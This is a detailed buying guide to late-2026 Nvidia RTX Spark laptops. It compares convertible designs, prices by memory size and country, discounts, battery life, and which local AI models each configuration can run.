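The hinge rotates 360 degrees. With the hinge partly open, the laptop can stand on its edges like a tent, or rest on its keyboard with the screen facing the viewer for a presentation or film. The screen can also fold flat against the underside of the keyboard half, which turns the laptop into a tablet.

An ordinary laptop's screen is awkward to draw on because it stands almost upright and wobbles under pressure. A folded screen can lie on a desk, where it supports the artist's hand. Lines also appear directly under the pen, unlike on a touchpad. Someone taking notes can write on a document or sketch a diagram without a keyboard in the way.

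MSI supplies its Nano Pen with the laptop. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Előrendelhető az MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ laptop* (2026), the pen fits into a recess under the case and charges there.

A 16-inch tablet is heavy, however. Lenovo's 2-in-1 weighs 1.94 kg, about three times as much as a large ordinary tablet. The MSI has the same screen size and almost the same battery capacity, so it probably weighs about the same. Most people will want to rest either machine on a desk or their lap.

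Lenovo and MSI have both been credited with the first RTX Spark convertible. Windows Latest's *First look at the Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1* (2026) credited Lenovo in July, but MSI had announced its convertible in June. On October 24, AsiaOne's *MSI Malaysia unveils the Prestige N16 Flip AI+* (2026) still described MSI's as the only convertible of the first wave. That was true of the laptops announced in June, but Best Buy was selling Lenovo's convertible by October 26.

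### MSI's preorders and delivery

MSI opened preorders on October 7. AsiaOne gives October 8, probably because it was already the next day in Asia. GamesRadar+ included MSI in its list of US preorders, but MSI's US price, retailers and exact delivery date are unclear. Hunt's roundup pictured the laptop and covered starting prices from $2,599 to $3,799, so the 32 GB version probably cost no more than $3,799.

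Prices started at €3,449 in Germany. SoyaCincau's *MSI Prestige N16 Flip A+ with NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X now available* (2026) lists a starting price of RM19,699 in Malaysia. Timm expected sales to begin later in October, and Leveluplogy's *MSI、NVIDIA RTX Spark搭載ノートPC「Prestige N16 Flip AI+ C1XM」シリーズを10⽉23⽇に発売* (2026) gives October 23 as the Japanese release date.

HardverFokusz.hu also reports a bundle for people who buy by the end of the year. It includes a 128 GB drive, an MSI Care Plus service plan and accidental damage cover. MSI values it at $299, though the offer may vary by country.

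### MSI's case for local AI

MSI named creators, AI developers and gamers as the intended buyers of the Prestige N16 Flip AI+. In June, it promised that the laptop would run personal agents and large language models locally. MSI didn't name an assistant or agent program of its own in that announcement, so owners may have to choose and install one themselves.

Hartware's *Vorverkaufsstart für MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ mit NVIDIA RTX Spark* (2026), which reprints part of the October press release in German, describes agents that take over tasks, create images and other material, and help with programming. MSI claims that running supported AI work on the laptop improves privacy, reduces cloud costs and shortens response times by avoiding network delay.

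The claim about response times is the weakest. A network delay is usually a fraction of a second, while a long answer can take many seconds to generate. Data center hardware normally generates text much faster than a laptop running the same model, so the cloud will often finish first. Local AI has a clearer speed advantage for very short tasks or on a poor connection. The cost argument resembles the one ASUS made, but MSI doesn't estimate how much a buyer could save.

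Timm thought RTX Spark's high prices showed it was mainly for AI, even though MSI's slogan, "AI. Create. Play.", gives equal space to creative work and games. The AI argument depends largely on the 128 GB version, which costs more than twice as much as the 32 GB one in Germany. The cheaper versions make more sense for people who want to draw on the screen and only need smaller AI models.

No independent review of the Prestige N16 Flip AI+ appears to have come out by early December 2026. Artists would be better off waiting for one if they can, because it is hard to tell from MSI's specifications how accurate the pen is or how hot the case gets in tablet mode. Barr's experience with Lenovo's convertible is also a reason not to assume the MSI will be as fast as other laptops with the same chip.

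## Prices by memory size and by country

In October 2026, known US prices for RTX Spark laptops ranged from $2,599.99 to $6,999.99. Memory accounts for more of that range than any other factor, but makers usually sell more memory together with a better chip, a larger drive or a sharper screen, so the price difference between two laptops is a poor guide to the cost of the memory alone.

### US launch prices

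All prices in this table are from October 2026. Two are estimates based on what Microsoft charges for memory, and MSI's is an upper limit inferred from the range of preorder prices.

| Memory | Laptop | N1X version | Storage | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | lower | 512 GB | $2,599.99 (October 7) |
| 24 GB | ASUS ProArt P14 | lower | 512 GB | $2,599.99 (October 9) |
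| 24 GB | ASUS ProArt P16 | probably lower | 512 GB | $2,799.99 (October 24) |
| 32 GB | Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | lower | 1 TB | $2,999.99 (October 16) |
| 32 GB | HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | higher | 1 TB | $3,199 (October 16) |
| 32 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | lower | 1 TB | $3,299.99 (October 16) |
| 32 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | higher | 1 TB | $3,699.99 (October 7) |
| 32 GB | MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | higher | 1 TB | probably at most $3,799 (October 7) |
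| 48 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | higher | 1 TB | about $4,070 (estimate) |
| 64 GB | Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | higher | 1 TB | $3,750 (October 26) |
| 64 GB | ASUS ProArt P16 | probably higher | 1 TB | $4,399.99 (October 24) |
| 64 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | higher | 1 TB | about $4,430 (estimate) |
| 64 GB | Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | higher | 2 TB | $4,499.99 (October 16) |
| 128 GB | Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | higher | 1 TB | $5,899.99 (October 7) |
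| 128 GB (inferred) | HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | higher | probably 2 TB | $6,229 (October 16) |
| 128 GB | ASUS ProArt P16 | higher | 2 TB | $6,999.99 (October 24) |
| unclear | Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | lower | unclear | $3,000 (October 26) |
| unclear | Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | unclear | unclear | $3,799 (October 7) |
| 32, 64 or 128 GB | HP OmniBook X 14 | either | 1 or 2 TB | unclear |

Three of the prices are from Antonline, a US online shop. Windows Central's *The RTX Spark has launched, and Antonline is selling laptops* listed them on October 16, but reported that some of the shop's RTX Spark laptops were out of stock or available only for preorder, so a buyer may not have been able to get all three that day.

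Antonline lists a Surface with 32 GB of memory and the lower-end chip, a configuration missing from Windows Central's earlier list. The Surface with 1 TB of storage that Amazon listed for $3,199.99 around the same time is probably the same configuration, since its price is only $100 below Antonline's.

Antonline sold the Surface and Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n with the same chip, memory and storage capacity, and the Yoga cost $300 less. The Surface has the lower starting price only because Microsoft sells a version with less memory and half the storage.

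No maker is cheapest at every memory size. The Surface and the ProArt P14 tie for the lowest price at 24 GB. The Yoga Pro 9n is cheapest at 32 GB, though HP charges only about $200 more for a laptop with a higher-tier chip. At 64 GB, Lenovo's convertible costs $650 less than the next cheapest laptop with a known price. The Surface has the lowest known price at 128 GB, which is surprising because Microsoft charges so much for the 32 GB version with the same chip.

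### The $2,399 starting price

Reports differ on Nvidia's own starting price. AiSeek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (2026), an apparently machine-written summary of an Nvidia blog post, gave $2,399 on October 18. CoRRiENTE's launch report, published a day earlier, gave $2,599 and said prices and configurations would vary by region.

The higher figure is almost certainly right for the US launch. It matches the lowest preorder price, and on October 9 GamesRadar+ found two laptops with the 18-core chip at $2,599.99, the Surface at Amazon and the ProArt P14 at Best Buy. AiSeek doesn't link the lower price to any maker or model.

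Best Buy discounted the ProArt P14 to $2,399.99 in late November, but that was more than a month after AiSeek's article, so the number can't have come from the discount. Nvidia may have made a mistake or known of a promotion that never reached the main shops, or AiSeek may have misread the post. At launch, a buyer needed at least $2,600 before tax.

### What a gigabyte of memory costs

The most expensive Surface in the table has 104 GB more memory than the cheapest and costs $3,300 more. That is about $32 per gigabyte, but this overstates the cost of memory because the higher price also covers a faster chip and a better drive. Including Antonline's 32 GB model splits the increase into three steps.

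| Step | Price increase | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB to 32 GB, lower chip | $700 | 8 GB of memory, 512 GB more storage on a faster drive, possibly Windows 11 Pro |
| Lower to higher chip, both with 32 GB | $400 | the better chip, possibly Windows 11 Pro |
| 32 GB to 128 GB, higher chip | $2,200 | 96 GB of memory |

The last step is the only one that changes the memory alone, so the estimates in the price table use its rate of about $23 per gigabyte. At this rate, all 104 GB would account for about $2,380 of the $3,300, leaving roughly $920 for the chip, the drive and Windows Pro. The first two steps are less certain because they mix Microsoft's list prices with a price from one shop, Antonline, which may have charged slightly more or less than Microsoft for the same machine.

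The $23 rate also seems plausible for Lenovo. Antonline charged $1,500 more for the 64 GB Yoga Pro 9n than for the 32 GB one, and the more expensive version has the higher chip and another terabyte of storage. If Lenovo charges as much as Microsoft for the memory and the chip, then:

$1,500 − (32 × $23) − $400 ≈ $360

That is a believable price for a terabyte of fast storage. HP may charge more for memory. The two known versions of the OmniBook Ultra 16 differ in price by $3,030. If about $360 of that pays for a larger drive, the extra 96 GB of memory costs around $28 per gigabyte. This estimate depends on the more expensive model having 128 GB of memory and a 2 TB drive, which is likely but not certain.

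These are the prices buyers pay for memory upgrades. Laptop makers have often charged much more for extra memory than they pay for it, and buyers can't avoid the markup by installing their own because the memory is soldered.

GamesRadar+ blames a memory shortage for the high prices, though none of the six makers has said so. The explanation fits the expensive versions better than the cheap ones. At Microsoft's upgrade rate, 128 GB would cost about $2,940, half the price of the top Surface. The 24 GB in the cheapest Surface would cost about $550, a fifth of its price, so that model would still cost more than $2,000 if the memory were free.

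So shortages probably explain part of the starting price, but not most of it. The rest must come from the cost of the chip, screen, case and other parts, and from the companies' profits. The companies have little reason to reveal how the money is divided.

### Prices in other countries

Prices in Britain, Australia and the eurozone include tax, while US prices don't. Value-added tax (VAT) is 20 percent in Britain and 19 percent in Germany, and Australia's equivalent is 10 percent. US sales tax is added at checkout and ranges from zero in Oregon to around 10 percent in some cities. The table therefore gives prices with and without tax where possible.

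| Country | Laptop | Price | Price without VAT or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Surface Laptop Ultra, 24 GB | £2,599 (November 21) | about £2,166 |
| Britain | ProArt P14, memory unclear | £3,199.99 (November 23) | about £2,667 |
| Australia | Surface Laptop Ultra, 24 GB | AU$4,399 (November 21) | about AU$3,999 |
| Germany | Prestige N16 Flip AI+, 32 GB | €3,449 (October preorder) | about €2,898 |
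| Malaysia | Prestige N16 Flip AI+, cheapest version | RM19,699 (fall 2026) | unclear |

The Surface prices are from Hanson. At first glance, Microsoft simply replaced the dollar sign with a pound sign, which would be a bad deal for British buyers because a pound is worth more than a dollar. But about £433 of the British price is VAT. Before tax, the two prices are equal when a pound buys $1.20:

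$2,599.99 ÷ £2,166 ≈ $1.20

The pound has usually been worth more than that in recent years, so Microsoft probably charges British buyers somewhat more. At $1.30 to the pound, for example, the British price before tax is about 8 percent higher than the US price.

ASUS's pricing seems more favorable to British buyers. The version of the ProArt P14 that England reviewed cost $3,699 in the US and £3,199.99 in Britain. If both prices are for the same configuration, they match before tax at about $1.39 to the pound. At $1.30, the British price before tax would be about 6 percent lower than the American one. British buyers choosing between these two laptops would therefore do better to compare the prices in pounds than to rely on American reviewers' judgments of which is better value.

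Australians seem to pay about the same as Americans for the Surface before tax. The two pre-tax prices are equal at an exchange rate of 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, which is close to the rate during much of 2025.

MSI's US price is unclear, but its German price without VAT converts to about $3,330 at $1.15 to the euro, which is consistent with the likely US maximum of $3,799. The 128 GB version costs more than twice as much in Germany. The difference before tax is over €30 for each extra gigabyte of memory, though it also covers another terabyte of storage and a sharper screen.

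The same laptop looks much more expensive in Malaysia. Even at 4.5 ringgit to the dollar, RM19,699 is nearly $4,400, well above the highest starting price on the US preorder list. MSI may charge more there, or its cheapest Malaysian version may have more than 32 GB of memory.

The last column applies to buyers who can reclaim VAT, as many British and German businesses can. For them, the cheapest Surface costs about £2,166 in Britain.

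### Sale dates outside the US

CoRRiENTE described the October 16 launch as worldwide, with sales through the makers' online stores and major retailers, but some models may not have reached every country that day.

The delays were clearest in Japan, where MSI's convertible went on sale on October 23 and Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n on November 2. Nvidia also displayed ASUS, Dell and HP laptops in Tokyo that day, but it is unclear whether Japanese shops were already selling them. The display included the MSI, which had been on sale for more than a week, so a laptop's presence there doesn't show whether it had been released.

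Some models were still unavailable in Malaysia after the launch. EMARQUE's *RTX Spark Laptops* lists six laptops and two desktops for sale there, while the makers had announced nine laptops by September. The shop confirms Malaysian prices one brand at a time as each company releases them, so buyers may wait longer for a price than for the laptop's announcement. It handles warranty claims locally.

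Nvidia also held launch events in Berlin, Istanbul, Seoul and Taipei, according to AiSeek. The Istanbul event took place at a branch of Vatan Bilgisayar, a Turkish electronics chain, which suggests that Nvidia expected to sell the laptops in Turkey. But the events don't show which models were in stock. Launch prices in local currency are unclear for all four places, apart from MSI's in Germany. Prices and sale dates in India are also unclear.

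### Discounts in November

US shops began cutting prices less than three weeks after the launch. The discounts below are relative to the October prices for the same configurations.

| Laptop | Price before discount | Reduced price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBook Ultra 16, 32 GB | $3,199 | $2,799 (November 5) | $400 (12.5%) |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, 24 GB | $2,599.99 | $2,537 (about November 21) | $63 (2%) |
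| Yoga Pro 9n, 32 GB | $2,999.99 | $2,829 (November 22) | $171 (6%) |
| ProArt P14, 24 GB | $2,599.99 | $2,399.99 (late November) | $200 (8%) |
| OmniBook Ultra 16, probably 32 GB | $3,199 | probably $2,699 (November 29) | $500 (16%) |

The Surface had the smallest discount. Walmart took less than $5 off the 24 GB model, while Amazon's reduction was $63. Microsoft's laptop may have been selling well enough at full price, or Microsoft may have allowed shops smaller discounts.

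On November 27, Bowden (2026) recommended the ProArt P14 to people curious about the new chip in *This RTX Spark laptop is the first good deal I've seen*. The P14 was the cheapest RTX Spark laptop at that point, but HP's discount earlier in the month had been twice as large, and the $500 reduction that Bowden reported two days later was larger still.

For most people who can spend another $300, the discounted HP is probably the better deal. It probably comes with 8 GB more memory, twice the storage and the higher-end chip, though it is much heavier than the P14. Someone who only wants to try small AI models or needs a laptop for travel may reasonably prefer to save the money.

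Roach reported the same discount on the 32 GB P14, so buyers may want to check the memory size before ordering. Tom's Guide's P14 review page listed one 14-inch model with 512 GB of storage for $2,399.99 at Best Buy and another for $3,049 at Amazon. The listings didn't include the memory size, so the $649 gap could be due to different versions or just different shops.

The Surface listings on TechRadar's review page had a similar problem. They included laptops for $1,699.99 and $1,918.58, one with 256 GB of storage and the other with 16 GB of memory. Microsoft doesn't sell the Surface Laptop Ultra with so little of either, so these were almost certainly ordinary Surface Laptops. In November 2026, a supposed RTX Spark laptop at $1,700 was much more likely to be a different product.

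Bowden described the Black Friday prices as temporary. It is unclear which lasted beyond Cyber Monday, November 30, so the October prices are a safer basis for a December budget.

### Compared with the MacBook Pro

Hanson gives prices in three countries for the cheapest Surface and its closest Apple rival, the 14-inch MacBook Pro with a touchscreen.

| | US | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
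| Surface Laptop Ultra, 512 GB | $2,599.99 | £2,599 | AU$4,399 |
| 14-inch MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $2,899 | £2,899 | AU$4,599 |
| Difference | $299 | £300 | AU$200 |

Hanson considers the MacBook better value despite its higher price, and a comparison at equal storage supports this. At launch, Antonline's 1 TB Surface cost $3,299.99, about $400 more than the MacBook, even with the lower-end chip. With the higher-end chip, the difference is about $800. The case for the MacBook is strongest in Australia, where it costs AU$200 more but has the larger drive and what Hanson considers a much better screen.

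Other RTX Spark laptops compare better with the MacBook. After discounts, the 32 GB Yoga Pro 9n cost $70 less and the HP probably cost $200 less, both with 1 TB of storage. These comparisons slightly favor the Windows laptops because they use sale prices for them but Apple's list price for the MacBook, which shops often discount in November too.

Apple, like Microsoft, charges extra for memory, so someone who wants to run large AI models needs to compare versions with enough memory to run them. At the low end, the $2,399.99 ProArt P14 was about $500 cheaper than the MacBook, enough to matter to someone who wants CUDA and doesn't need much storage.

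## Battery life as claimed and as measured

Microsoft claims the Surface Laptop Ultra can play video for up to 15 hours, and Tom's Guide measured 12.5 hours of battery life on the ASUS ProArt P14. Both figures almost certainly reflect light use. A demanding AI job would probably drain any RTX Spark laptop in one to two hours, because the chip hardly slows down when unplugged and so uses about as much power as it does plugged in.

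### Battery sizes and makers' claims

Battery capacity is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A 90 Wh battery can supply 90 watts for one hour or 9 watts for ten hours. The last column of the table shows the average power the whole laptop can use if the battery is to last an eight-hour working day.

| Laptop | Battery | Maker's claimed hours | Average power for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | unclear | up to 15 (video) or 12 (web), at 150 nits | unclear |
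| ASUS ProArt P16 | up to 99 Wh | unclear | 12.4 W |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | up to 90 Wh | unclear | 11.3 W |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | 99 Wh | unclear | 12.4 W |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | 80 Wh | unclear | 10 W |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 92.5 Wh | unclear | 11.6 W |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | 99.9 Wh | unclear | 12.5 W |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 99.9 Wh | unclear | 12.5 W |

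The 16-inch laptops from ASUS, HP, Lenovo and MSI already have batteries about as large as airlines' usual 100 Wh limit allows, so longer battery life would have to come from lower power use.

Nvidia's launch phrase, "all-day battery life", has no agreed meaning. If it means eight hours, the table shows that it can only apply to light work. The laptops with known battery capacities can average only 10 to 12.5 watts over that time, while the N1X alone can draw 45 to 80 watts when busy.

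Microsoft made a similar promise in June. Expert Reviews' *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra arrives with Nvidia’s RTX Spark on board* (2026) compared the claimed battery life to that of laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, which are known for running a long time on a charge. By October, Microsoft had become more careful. Its product page lists "all-day battery life" for the ordinary Surface Laptop but gives the Ultra's battery life in hours.

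Microsoft ran both of its battery tests in September on preproduction laptops with the higher-end N1X, 64 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage. For the 15-hour figure, the laptops played a 1080p video at 24 frames a second in Windows Media Player until the battery ran out. For the 12-hour figure, they loaded twelve popular websites in multiple tabs. In both tests, Microsoft kept Wi-Fi on, set the screen's brightness to 150 nits and left the other settings at their defaults.

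The web figure is a better guide to ordinary work than the video figure. Playing video uses little power on a modern chip because a small dedicated circuit does most of the decoding. Browsing used about 25 percent more power (15 ÷ 12 = 1.25), and many people's work is more demanding than browsing.

A brightness of 150 nits is also rather low. A screen that dim is comfortable to read in many offices but hard to read near a sunny window, and Microsoft advertises this one for use "indoors or out". Anyone who bought the Surface for its unusually bright screen will probably get fewer hours than Microsoft did.

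### The ProArt P14's 12.5 hours

The clearest independent figure comes from Tom's Guide, where England measured 12.5 hours on the ProArt P14 and considered that respectable. It is unclear what the laptop was doing during the test or how bright the screen was. But the result does give an idea of how much power the laptop used. If it had the 90 Wh battery:

90 Wh ÷ 12.5 hours = 7.2 W

ASUS advertises "up to" 90 Wh, so the tested laptop may have had a smaller battery, in which case it used even less power. Either way, the screen, storage, Wi-Fi and chip together used about 7 watts, so the N1X must have been close to idle for most of the test, as it would be during web browsing or video playback.

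England attributes the long battery life partly to ASUS's limit on the chip's power. That limit probably contributed little to the 12.5 hours, since a nearly idle chip rarely reaches it. It should matter more in heavy work such as 3D rendering, where the battery would drain more slowly and the job might use less energy overall, despite taking longer.

### Why reviewers disagree about the Surface

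England also reviewed the Surface on October 16. Tom's Guide's *I broke up with my MacBook Pro for Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* describes battery life as one of the drawbacks. It is unclear how many hours the Surface verdicts are based on, but most of the reviewers said what they were comparing the laptop with.

| Reviewer | Version tested | Verdict on battery life | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
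| Barr, Gizmodo | 128 GB, higher N1X | enough for a work day | a work day |
| England, Tom's Guide | unclear | behind Apple | Apple's laptops |
| Hellard, ITPro | unclear | mediocre | unclear |
| Hanson, TechRadar | unclear | disappointing | the MacBook Pro |

Barr and Hanson may well agree on the facts. If the Surface lasted ten hours and a MacBook Pro lasted 18, Barr could work all day without a charger, and Hanson would still be right that the Surface's battery life is "drastically shorter". Barr also praised RTX Spark laptops for not sacrificing battery life for speed. That makes most sense as a comparison with gaming laptops, which often need a charger well before the end of the day.

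Hellard's verdict is harder to reconcile with Barr's. Hellard found the battery life disappointing even for office workers, whose email and documents should use little power. Either Hellard got fewer hours than Barr or expected an office laptop to last much longer than one working day. Without the hours, it is impossible to tell which.

Some of the disagreement could also come from how the reviewers used the laptop. A brighter screen uses more power, as do programs that need Prism emulation, so two people could get quite different results from identical machines even if both spent the day on tasks they considered ordinary.

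England's two reviews offer the best comparison between RTX Spark laptops, because the same person wrote both for the same outlet. England counted battery life as a strength of the P14 and a weakness of the Surface. This suggests that the P14 lasts longer, as one would expect from a smaller laptop, but doesn't prove it, because the complaint about the Surface was that it trails Apple, and the P14 might too.

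Reviewers also disagreed about HP's OmniBook Ultra 16, with Rubino more impressed by its battery life than Killian and Polanco were. Killian's laptop probably had four times as much memory as Rubino's, but the extra memory probably doesn't use enough power to explain the difference. Polanco and England both wrote for Tom's Guide, and Polanco was less impressed by the HP's battery life than England was by the P14's, even though the HP's battery has about 10 percent more capacity. The HP's larger screen may partly explain this.

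Chiappetta judged battery life across the platform "decent". That seems a fair summary of the reviews, which are mostly positive when battery life is measured against a working day and mostly negative when it is compared with a MacBook's.

### Compared with Apple

Both England and Hanson put the Surface behind Apple on battery life. England says the chip trades some efficiency for a large pool of memory, strong graphics and better local AI performance. That tradeoff is reasonable for someone who needs CUDA, but poor for someone who mostly writes documents while traveling.

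Microsoft's product page compares the Surface with a MacBook Pro on graphics and AI video but not on battery life, perhaps because the MacBook's battery lasts longer.

It is less clear how other RTX Spark laptops compare with a MacBook. The P14 lasted 12.5 hours in its test, but a fair comparison would need a MacBook result from the same test at the same brightness.

### How long a battery lasts during AI work

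Neither of Microsoft's battery tests involved AI, although local AI is the main reason to buy an expensive RTX Spark laptop. It is also unclear how much power a finished laptop draws while running a model. TechSpot reports that a forum user, Fouquin, claimed to have found a prototype Surface by a road near Microsoft's headquarters and spent several weeks testing it, including its power efficiency. But an unconfirmed prototype would be a weak basis for estimating the battery life of the laptops in shops.

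The chip's power range allows a rough estimate of battery life instead. The figures below assume that the chip runs continuously at either 45 or 80 watts, the two ends of that range, and that the screen and other parts use another 5 watts. Five watts is plausible because the whole P14 seems to have averaged only about 7 watts in light use.

| Laptop | Battery | Chip at 45 W | Chip at 80 W |
|---|---|---|---|
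| OmniBook X 14 | 80 Wh | 96 minutes | 56 minutes |
| ProArt P14 | 90 Wh | 108 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Yoga Pro 9n | 92.5 Wh | 111 minutes | 65 minutes |
| ProArt P16, OmniBook Ultra 16, Yoga 9n 2-in-1, Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 99–99.9 Wh | about 2 hours | about 70 minutes |

Each maker chooses how much power the chip can draw, so a given laptop may not reach 80 watts. The P14 is probably close to the lower end because of its power limit. Generating images or video keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy and should drain the battery quickly. Generating text depends more on memory speed, so the chip may draw less than its limit and the battery may last longer than the table suggests.

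Few people run a model without a break, however. An agent might work for a minute and then wait for its owner to read the result. If the P14's chip were busy a quarter of the time, drawing 50 watts in total during those periods and 7.2 watts otherwise, the average would be:

(0.25 × 50) + (0.75 × 7.2) ≈ 17.9 W

A 90 Wh battery would then last about five hours. If the chip were busy only a tenth of the time, the battery would last nearly eight hours. A laptop could therefore get through a working day without charging if its owner used a local model occasionally, but not if an agent worked for hours on its own.

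### Does the chip slow down on battery power?

At the IFA fair in September, Nvidia also assured a journalist that performance would be roughly the same on battery power as on the charger, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's game-changing RTX Spark laptops are coming in October* (2026). Nvidia didn't let journalists run benchmarks there, so they couldn't check the claim. The article also points out that Apple has long advertised this about its chips. Similar performance on battery would be a bigger change for people used to Windows gaming laptops.

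The evidence since then supports Nvidia. In Microsoft's 20 benchmarks, the Surface kept nearly all its speed on battery power. Excluding the worst result, scores on battery must have averaged about 99.8 percent of plugged-in scores. The best result was slightly higher on battery, probably because of normal variation between runs.

Microsoft had an interest in that result, but an independent test reached much the same conclusion. England, who had doubted Nvidia's promise, tested it for Tom's Guide and conceded that Nvidia was right (*I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same*, October 9). It is unclear which laptop England used or how large the differences were.

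The result is plausible because the N1X uses much less power than the processor and graphics card of a large gaming laptop, which together can draw well over 100 watts. Even at 80 watts, an N1X would take more than an hour to drain a 99 Wh battery, and laptop batteries can generally discharge at that rate.

The promise, though, only compares a laptop's unplugged speed with its own plugged-in speed. The P14 could keep all of its speed when unplugged and still be slower than a P16, because its lower power limit also applies when plugged in. A low limit makes the promise easier to keep. Some laptops reduce their power when the battery is nearly empty, and Microsoft doesn't give the charge level in its tests, so it is uncertain whether these laptops stay as fast at low charge.

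Heat may be the more practical problem. People often use unplugged laptops on their laps, where a chip running at full speed gives off as much heat as it does on a desk. England found that the Surface can get hot quickly and that the P14 was too hot for a lap.

Microsoft tested speed in Windows's "Best Performance" mode but measured the 12 and 15 hours of battery life with the default settings, during tasks that need little of that speed. In "Best Performance" mode, the battery will probably run out sooner than claimed during rendering or AI work.

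## Which AI models each memory size can run, and how fast

An RTX Spark laptop with 24 GB of memory can run AI models with up to about 25 billion parameters, and one with 128 GB can run models with 120 billion or more. Memory size mostly determines whether a model runs, while speed depends more on how many parameters the model uses for each token. When Nvidia tested four models on the same laptop, they generated text at speeds from 28 to 101 tokens per second.

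### How much memory a model needs

The parameters take up most of the space. A byte has 8 bits, so their size is:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes

For a model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each, that gives:

120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB

Real files are usually larger. Four-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, which brings Nvidia's NVFP4 format to an average of 4.5 bits per parameter and this model to 67.5 GB. Developers also often keep the most sensitive layers in more bits. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with about 30 billion parameters, would take up 17 GB at 4.5 bits, but IntuitionLabs gives 22 GB for the NVFP4 version. A model's download size is therefore a more reliable guide than an estimate from its parameter count.

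The laptop also needs memory for the conversation. Most language models store some numbers for every token so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text before writing the next token. Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, measured about 1 GB for 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is unusually little, because only 8 of the model's 88 layers store these numbers. Bartlett calculates that it would need 11 times as much if every layer did.

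The table below assumes that Windows and open programs use 8 GB of memory and the conversation uses 2 GB. In a name such as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, "35B" means the model has 35 billion parameters and "A3B" means it uses 3 billion of them for each token.

| Laptop memory | Left for parameters | Largest model at 4.5 bits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 14 GB | about 25 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B (about 4 GB in total) |
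| 32 GB | 22 GB | about 39 billion | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (about 20 GB) |
| 48 GB | 38 GB | about 68 billion | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B at 8.5 bits (about 37 GB) |
| 64 GB | 54 GB | about 96 billion | Qwen3.8 27B at 16 bits (54 GB) |
| 128 GB | up to 118 GB | up to about 210 billion | GPT-OSS 120B |

The 128 GB figures are upper limits because Windows doesn't let the GPU use all of the memory.

A 64 GB laptop is too small for a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The parameters alone need 60 GB, and a conversation needs more. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) links to a test by StorageReview, a hardware site, of a Dell desktop with the closely related GB10 chip. The 64 GB version performed as well as the 128 GB version until it ran out of memory at 58.8 GB.

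A model slightly too large for memory may still start if the computer can read part of it from the drive. But even a fast drive supplies only about 7 to 14 GB a second, compared with about 300 from the N1X's memory, so the model would usually be too slow to be useful.

Buyers of 24 GB laptops have to choose fairly small models. Nvidia (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB, which needs as little as 4 GB, on October 23. It supports 35 languages and can operate other programs, and Nvidia intends it mainly for voice assistants and game characters. It leaves plenty of memory for other work, but it can't replace a large model for difficult programming tasks.

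### What "24GB" means in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt

Nvidia released a much larger model on October 15, the day before the laptops went on sale. Its full name is Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB, which could easily suggest that a 24 GB laptop can run it. With 74 billion parameters, that would allow only about 2.6 bits for each:

24 GB × 8 ÷ 74 billion ≈ 2.6 bits

The parameters actually average about 2.4 bits, because the 24 GB has to cover more than parameters. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), estimates the memory as follows:

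| Part | Memory |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 22.01 GB |
| Conversation of 131,072 tokens and working space | 0.87 GB |
| Small drafting model that speeds up writing | 0.96 GB |
| **Total for text** | **about 23.8 GB** |
| Extra parts for understanding images | 1.68 GB |
| **Total with images** | **about 25.5 GB** |

The "24GB" figure is therefore the memory that the AI model alone needs for text. On an RTX Spark laptop, Windows and every open program share the same memory, so a laptop with 24 GB has too little to run the model.

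A separate graphics card with 24 GB can be enough to run Bolt. Bartlett ran it on an RTX 3090, an older Nvidia card, and had more than 2 GB to spare with room for a full-length conversation. But Bartlett noticed that the smallest graphics card in Nvidia's setup instructions has 32 GB.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running and training AI models, recommends at least 32 GB for the two-bit versions and 48 to 64 GB for more headroom. It lists 24 GB as enough for one version, a 20.7 GB download that stores some parameters in about one bit each. On a laptop, that would leave only about 3 GB for Windows and everything else, so 24 GB is really an option for graphics cards.

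A 32 GB laptop should be able to run the normal version with about 8 GB left over, or 6.5 GB if the model also has to process images. That is tight, and Windows's limit on GPU memory could cause problems. In its launch announcement, which Gibson reprinted, Nvidia promises Bolt only for "supported RTX Spark configurations". The 48 GB versions of the Surface Laptop Ultra and the ProArt P14 are safer choices for running Bolt alongside other programs.

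### What Bolt loses in quality

Nvidia made Bolt by shrinking a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which have most of their parameters in groups called experts and use a few experts in each layer for every token. Nvidia removed the less useful experts and narrowed others, which left 74 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they still took up 148 GB.

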